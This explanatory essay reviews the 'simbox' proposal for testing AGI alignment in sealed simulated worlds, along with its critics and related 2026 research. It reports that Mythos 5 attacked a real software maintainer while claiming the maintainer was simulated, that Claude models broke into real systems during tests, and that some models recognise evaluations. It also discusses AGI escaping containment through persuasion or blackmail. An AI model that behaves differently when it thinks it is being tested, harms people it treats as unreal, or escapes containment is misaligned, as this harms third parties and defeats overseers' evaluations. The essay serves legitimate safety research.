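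Cannell replied that his worlds would not allow computers. Minds there would be separate from matter, so no arrangement of matter could think or compute. The world could still look vast, as many video games do, because the program would generate places only as agents reached them. This solves McCluskey's problem, but Cannell concedes that a world without computing would make it harder to imitate the copying of human minds into computers, which McCluskey considers a key test of an AGI's loyalty.

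A reader of *Blog post review* argued that a test of altruism is useful only if the other inhabitants of the simulation are intelligent and humanlike, and that developers won't have such inhabitants unless they can already copy human minds. Cannell would partly solve this by having the agents grow up together. He would fill the rest of the world with characters that the simulation controls, like those in a video game.

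Language models have made that part easier. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a small simulated town with 25 characters, each run by a language model. The characters made plans, remembered conversations and spread invitations to a Valentine's Day party. The town is one of the closest things to a simbox society that anyone has built, and it weakens the reader's claim that only copied human minds would suffice. But the characters acted like people because their underlying model had learned from human writing, not because they had grown up in the town, and that training gave them the kind of knowledge a simbox must keep out.

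Another critic expected developers to train AGI on huge collections of text anyway, including plenty about programming and manipulating people. Such a system might persuade, bribe or blackmail someone in the laboratory into giving it internet access. Cannell agreed that it would be hard to contain and therefore hard to test, and he saw this as a reason not to build it that way. Developers did build their leading models that way, and researchers have since had to work with models that know they may be tested.

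### How often language models recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of AI models being tested and 333 of models in real use. They asked 12 models to tell the two apart and measured how often each model rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The newest model did best in each of the three families of closed models, and stronger models have appeared since.

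These figures probably overstate what a model notices without being asked, because the researchers asked directly. But a model may also recognise a test and not mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models it covered, a simple statistical probe could tell test prompts from real ones using only the model's internal activity.

Models don't always behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model because it appeared to recognise the test.

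A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model tried to slip malicious code into a real person's software project. It described the people it was targeting as simulated.

In October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the situation with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real outsider. Once about four had been added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. Yet with all 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

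Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found, from any model, favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model believes whatever lets it finish its task.

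They then put eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same kind. The technical setup is close to Cannell's simplest simbox, since one language model writes the world in text while another acts in it. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never did. But Anthropic's later models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had become better behaved or just better at spotting tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver such code in 32 percent of runs and stated in 89 percent that the results of its actions were fabricated.

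These findings support Cannell's view that sim-awareness spoils a test. They show that a sim-aware agent may behave well because it thinks someone is judging it, or badly because it thinks its victims aren't real. Keeping agents ignorant of computers should reduce both risks, but it wouldn't remove the second, because a villager could still decide that strangers are illusions or have no souls, and then treat them much as Mythos 5 treated the maintainer.

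Cannell's agents would live in a simulation without ever being told so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes almost the reverse. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

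### Models that know only the past

A language model can be built without knowledge of the modern world. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained only on text written before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it predicts that a second world war is unlikely and that 2026 will be a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model with an earlier cutoff. When the researchers trained it to follow instructions, they restricted its answers to words from historical documents to keep modern ideas out. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) also lists the Ranke-4B models, which have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

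This supports Cannell's claim that developers can control what an AI knows, but the models are small and the supply of old text is limited. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, or pieces of text, about half the number that Cannell gives for GPT-3, a model from 2020. Old books also solve only part of his problem, because they contain a great deal about divine judgement, even though they contain almost nothing about modern computers.

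Developers could instead remove selected topics from modern data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for AI models of proteins but that further training might undo its effects. This would matter less in a simbox, where developers also control what an agent learns later.

### What designers owe simulated agents

Cannell's worlds are meant to be harsh, and most of the agents in them lose. He thinks people should treat simulated agents as they would want to be treated if they were simulated themselves, but that this duty has to be balanced against the danger of unaligned AGI. The rule also conflicts somewhat with keeping agents unaware, since many people would want to know they were in a simulation.

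Cannell suggests some concessions that would take few resources, such as avoiding or faking some of the pain where developers might be able to. Any agent with preferences will find some situations worse than others, but he thinks the suffering of humans and animals goes beyond this. He cites suicide as evidence. Death leaves an agent with no empowerment, so an agent that wanted only empowerment would choose death only if it believed in a better afterlife. However, removing pain could make the test less informative, because developers can't observe how an agent responds to suffering in a world without it.

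Developers could also store agents instead of deleting them, so that someone can revive them later. In 2022 Cannell put the cost of storing 10 terabytes, his rough estimate for one mind, at about $100 a year. He expects future computers to run a mind on 10 watts, close to what the brain uses, for roughly $10 of electricity a year. Running 100 billion revived agents would then cost about $1 trillion a year, around 1 percent of the world's economic output in 2022. Storing that many would cost ten times as much at 2022 prices, but agents that share most of their knowledge should take up far less space. Cannell would archive all agents "of moral worth", but doesn't explain how developers would recognise them.

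## Whether good behaviour would carry over to the real world, and at what cost

Most agents that passed these tests would never leave their simulated world. Developers would take out only the design that produced them, which consists of the network's architecture, its learning rules and the code that sets its early goals. Cannell calls this design the seed and guesses that it would be about 100,000 lines of code. It includes nothing that any agent has learned. Developers would use the seed for one last training run in the real world.

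A simbox score is therefore evidence about a design, and only indirectly about the agent that developers release. Suppose a design has produced altruists in 95 of 100 simulated lives. Even if the real world made no difference, the released agent would have roughly a 1 in 20 chance of turning out selfish. Developers would have to evaluate that agent separately, without the main advantage of a simbox, because an agent growing up in the real world can find out that it is being judged.

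Cannell also lets trusted agents "graduate" to the real world. Developers would know much more about a graduate than about a new agent, but the graduate would have to cope with learning that its whole life had been staged. *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, a 2023 post that calls for a large open-source simbox project, lists two ways this could go wrong. An agent that behaved well because it believed a god was watching may lose that belief on arrival. An agent that learns how many of its predecessors the developers shut down may want revenge.

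The post proposes testing in advance how agents would respond to being wronged. Characters under human control would lie to the agents, insult them and kill other AIs, and developers would check whether the agents stayed loyal after becoming stronger than those characters. The writer compares this to expecting police officers to respect the law after someone kills a colleague, but admits that the officers can at least hope for a conviction. The test might reveal that a design produces vengeful agents. But it can't include the agents' discovery that their world is a simulation, because it depends on their not knowing.

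Developers could instead raise another agent of the same design in a simbox, tell it the truth from the start and let it out once it has grown up. This would avoid the shock, but the agent would know throughout its childhood that someone might be testing it.

### The gap that ignorance creates

Byrnes's central objection applies to newcomers as well as graduates. Cannell contains his agents by ensuring they have no concept of computation or simulation. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes calls this a great idea for preventing escape but a terrible one for avoiding a distribution shift. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers test a design and those in which they use it. The released agent will learn about computers, so the same training procedure could produce aligned agents inside the simbox and a misaligned one outside.

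Copying human minds into computers is an example of what might go wrong. In a simulated medieval village each person has one body, so an agent never has to decide whether a copy of its neighbour is still its neighbour. McCluskey asks in *Blog post review* whether an AGI would help him copy his mind the way he wants, without pressing him to do it before he is satisfied that the copy is faithful. He expects an agent with human-style altruism to also want to look good, as humans do, and such an agent might persuade people that it had made the right choice. Cannell is fairly optimistic that developers can solve the problem well enough for an aligned AGI working on this technology to be no more worrying than people working on it.

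Cannell replies to Byrnes that people born in 0 AD and 2000 AD differ little in how aligned they are, although their worlds differ a great deal. He adds that any useful method of aligning AI should be at least as robust as the human brain under such a mild change, and that developers can give agents magical counterparts of technology if they need to.

The comparison suits newcomers better than graduates, because each of these people grew up in the period they lived in. It does suggest that one recipe can produce decent people in quite different surroundings. But babies in both periods had parents, human faces to look at and bodies like everyone else's, and nobody in either period could copy themselves. It's also debatable how small the difference was, since many Roman households kept slaves as a matter of course. Much the same brains have therefore come to very different views about whose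 interests count. Cannell sets the robustness of the human brain as a standard, and the dispute is over whether an engineered design would meet it.

### Checking a theory or tinkering without one

Byrnes thinks the gap matters less when developers know what they are looking for. At one end of the scale he describes, developers have strong theoretical reasons to expect a design to be aligned and use a simbox to check the theory. At the other, they have no such reasons and adjust their agents until the scores improve. He puts Vanessa Kosoy's attempt to prove mathematically that an AGI would be safe near the first end, and at the second, building a capable AI without considering alignment and seeing how it turns out. Alex Turner's plan for training an AI to value diamonds falls in between. Developers would guess what a young AI is thinking in various situations and time rewards to encourage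 the right motives. The guesses may be wrong, but they suggest where the plan might fail and which tests would reveal it.

This affects which worlds developers build. If they share Byrnes's worry that an agent may help others only to relieve its own discomfort, they can build a world where it's easy to walk away from suffering and see whether the agent does. A team that is only tinkering may never think to build that world, and its agent might pass every test but still walk away once it reaches a place where that is easy.

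Cannell replied that a theory would be ideal but that developers mostly settle for tinkering, which is how deep learning progressed. Byrnes thinks Cannell undersells his plan, which contains fairly specific ideas about how alignment should arise and how it could fail. Deep learning is also a mixed precedent, because researchers who built a poor image classifier could look at its mistakes on real photographs and try again, but they may not get a second attempt if an AGI turns out badly in the real world.

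Byrnes doesn't think simboxes can test for every failure that could remain even with the best current theories. He is particularly worried about what happens when an agent first learns about computation. Researchers can't yet reason well about how that would change its goals, and testing it in a simbox is risky because an agent that understands computers is better placed to escape.

He still calls simbox testing an excellent idea. He would like people to start building the software and habits for it now, well before anyone has an AGI to test, and to decide exactly which tests to run. But he wants the testing to be an extra layer of protection, on top of other reasons to expect an AGI to be safe.

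### Altruism towards strangers

In the comments on *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Lao Mein imagined an altruistic human who grows up among humans and then has to serve intelligent spiders. This person might be kind to everyone they have known and still feel nothing for the spiders, or find what the spiders want repellent.

Under Cannell's main plan, the spiders would use the recipe that produced this person's altruism to raise a new child among spiders, rather than employ the person. This helps only if the recipe still works when spiders raise the child. A child whose innate circuits respond to human faces and voices might never bond with spiders, which have neither. So the inhabitants of a simbox should probably resemble real people in whatever features the agent's innate detector relies on, even if their world looks nothing like ours.

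Cannell also expects altruism to extend well beyond the agents that first inspired it. He wants designs that learn the values of whichever agents they meet, and he would test them on many kinds of agent with different values. He points out that people empathise with animals and even imaginary beings, which he explains as a side effect of a very general mechanism, one he calls "arguably overly general". But people's sympathies are also inconsistent, and many who love their dogs will readily kill a spider. One commenter raised a problem with too much generality. A simple animatronic robot gives people a strong but false impression that it has a mind, and an AGI devoted to empowering such robots would be doing the wrong thing.

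The commenter "the gears to ascension" worried that tests can't cover every situation. The 2023 post is more hopeful, arguing that an AI that does what people want in a million out of a million varied tests will probably do so in the real world as well. A perfect record is strong evidence about situations like the ones in the tests. An agent that fails in a fraction p of such situations has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests in a row. For a million tests, that chance is below 5 percent if p exceeds about 3 in a million. But the calculation doesn't cover kinds of situations that never came up in the tests, and a simulated world without computers leaves out many that an AGI would face in the real one.

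Cannell proposes a wider range of tests, and imagines the future film and game industries inventing scenarios with help from AI. He also thinks alignment is easier to simulate than many physical systems. A simulation of a nuclear weapon can be useless if its physics is slightly wrong, but helping a neighbour is much the same in any universe. This seems right for simple kindness, but it's less convincing for choices that depend on what is technically possible, such as whether to copy a mind.

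### Evidence from current models

No developer is known to have released an agent raised in a simbox, so the nearest evidence comes from language models. The UK AI Security Institute's replay of the Mythos 5 attack shows that a simulation can reproduce a real failure. But the researchers already knew what to look for, and to show that simulated tests predict behaviour, they would have needed to find the failure before it happened.

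The institute's invented scenarios don't settle the question either, because there is no comparable figure for how often the same models would attack in ordinary use. The real break-ins by Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation suggest that a model's behaviour may depend partly on what it believes about its surroundings, even when the belief is false. That would give Byrnes's objection some support, because a villager who has never heard of a computer and a new agent growing up in our world would have the same design but very different beliefs about where they are and what they can do.

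### The price of one more run

Cannell argues that simboxes would add little to the cost of AGI. Developers will have to train many agents before they find a design that works, whether or not they use simboxes. If they need N training runs, they can do all of them in simboxes and then train one final agent in the real world, for a total of N + 1. If N is 20, the extra run adds 5 percent.

Cannell estimates the cost of the extra run by treating the agent as a brain that performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and takes 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, to grow up. That comes to 10²⁵ operations. A graphics chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 300 years to do this, and that much chip time cost less than $10 million at 2022 prices. In another exchange he put the total at perhaps 10²⁶ operations, which would raise the cost to just under $100 million. Both amounts are well below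 the roughly $500 million a year that, by his figures, the AI company DeepMind was spending on research.

The argument assumes that a run costs no more inside a simbox than outside. If it costs k times as much, a programme of N runs costs k + 1/N times what it would have cost without simboxes. For 20 runs, that multiple is 1.05 if k is 1 and 10.05 if k is 10, in which case the extra run adds little to the total.

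A test of altruism needs more than one agent, which could raise k. McCluskey's biggest concern about simboxes is that they won't get enough computing power for a realistic environment. A village of 100 agents that each live for 32 years would take 10²⁷ operations, or up to $1 billion at the same prices. Cannell thinks 1,000 chips could run 100 to 1,000 agents at the speed of real life or faster, provided the agents share most of what they know. With 100 agents at normal speed, the chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in about four months. The agents would then have 32 years of experience between them, but none would be more than four months old, so the judges would have no adults to score. Running the agents faster would help. McCluskey also thinks that finding the right instincts by trial and error would require testing a wide variety of them, which he sees as conflicting with sharing minds.

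Another commenter, beren, thought data would be the larger burden. AI models learn from text that people have written over many centuries, and a simbox has to keep most of it out, so developers would have to regenerate a civilisation's worth of data inside, perhaps by letting agents live and interact for a very long time. Beth Barnes, who works on evaluating AI models, and janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, also raised the efficiency of learning from human text, most of which would be unavailable to an agent in a sealed world.

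Cannell replied that training an agent in a sealed run need not cost more. An agent raised in the present might spend five years learning to see and move before it learned language and went on the internet. One raised in a period long before the internet would develop in exactly the same way. He expects building the historical world to be cheap compared with training the agent.

A sealed simulated world is workable if agents can learn from as little text as people do. Someone growing up probably hears and reads fewer than a billion words. The 2023 post suggests paying people to write material for the simbox with the help of language models, and having three others check each text for anything that might reveal the simulation. At 15,000 words an hour, checking a billion words three times would take about 100 working years, which a large project could manage. Talkie, a language model trained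 only on text from before 1931, learned from roughly 200 billion words, which would take about 20,000 working years to check. The cost of a sealed world therefore depends heavily on whether AGI needs about as much text as a person or as much as today's language models.

### Rivals and self-improvement

beren also expected rival developers to skip the tests. Another commenter put the problem to Cannell with an example: if DeepMind carefully raises its AGI in a sandbox, Meta may raise one without a sandbox a year later. Cannell hoped that an aligned AGI would widen DeepMind's lead so quickly that Meta would no longer matter. This assumes that the careful developer finishes first, which is exactly what beren doubted. Cannell's other suggestion is more practical. Competing teams could share the simbox software and compare their alignment scores while keeping their designs secret, so that testing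 would cost each of them less.

McCluskey expects the approach to fail by default, either because computing costs make it uncompetitive or because developers release an AGI without testing it enough. He argues that evolution may have found the most efficient way to train intelligent agents in the environments available to it, but AI researchers keep finding and creating new environments. The success of models trained on internet text has since strengthened his point.

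beren's remaining objection was that an AGI might improve itself using algorithms that nobody has yet invented, and developers can't put those into a simulation. Cannell doubts that self-improvement would be explosive. If brains already compute about as efficiently as physics permits, a brain-like AGI has less room for sudden gains. McCluskey found his arguments decent but not new enough to shift the debate much. He also gave a probability of less than 1 percent that something about a simbox would prevent rapid self-improvement which then happened outside. But he wrote this before Cannell explained to him that nothing in these worlds could compute. An agent there has no computer on which to write a better version of itself, so the combination seems much more likely than McCluskey's figure suggests.

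A reader of the 2023 post similarly argued that tests in a world without programming reveal little about what an AI will do once it can program. Someone else suggested adding a system of magic that works like programming. The post's writer thought this would give agents too many clues that they lived in a computer, and preferred to start with tests that excluded programming. An AI that passed could then design a slightly more intelligent successor, which would be tested in a new simbox before anyone ran it in the real world. This is a reasonable answer to beren, because developers wouldn't have to foresee the new algorithms, only test each successor that used them. But the process would be slow and expensive. The writer estimated that a single run might cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

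### The project that didn't follow

Cannell imagined many simboxes of varying complexity. The 2023 post proposed perhaps three very large ones, because writing safe training material would be so expensive. AI researchers, game developers, artists and novelists would build them together as open-source projects, and the writer thought spending billions of dollars on them would not be strange. When a reader suggested comparing the idea with Cannell's, the writer adopted the word "simbox" and revised the plan. The writer later acknowledged in a comment that the high cost was a weakness.

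The call doesn't appear to have produced a project. Byrnes had already listed secure, easy-to-use sandbox software for large-scale machine learning among the safety projects people could start immediately. One developer was tempted to build something similar but hesitated because they lacked concrete objectives or a customer who wanted to use it.
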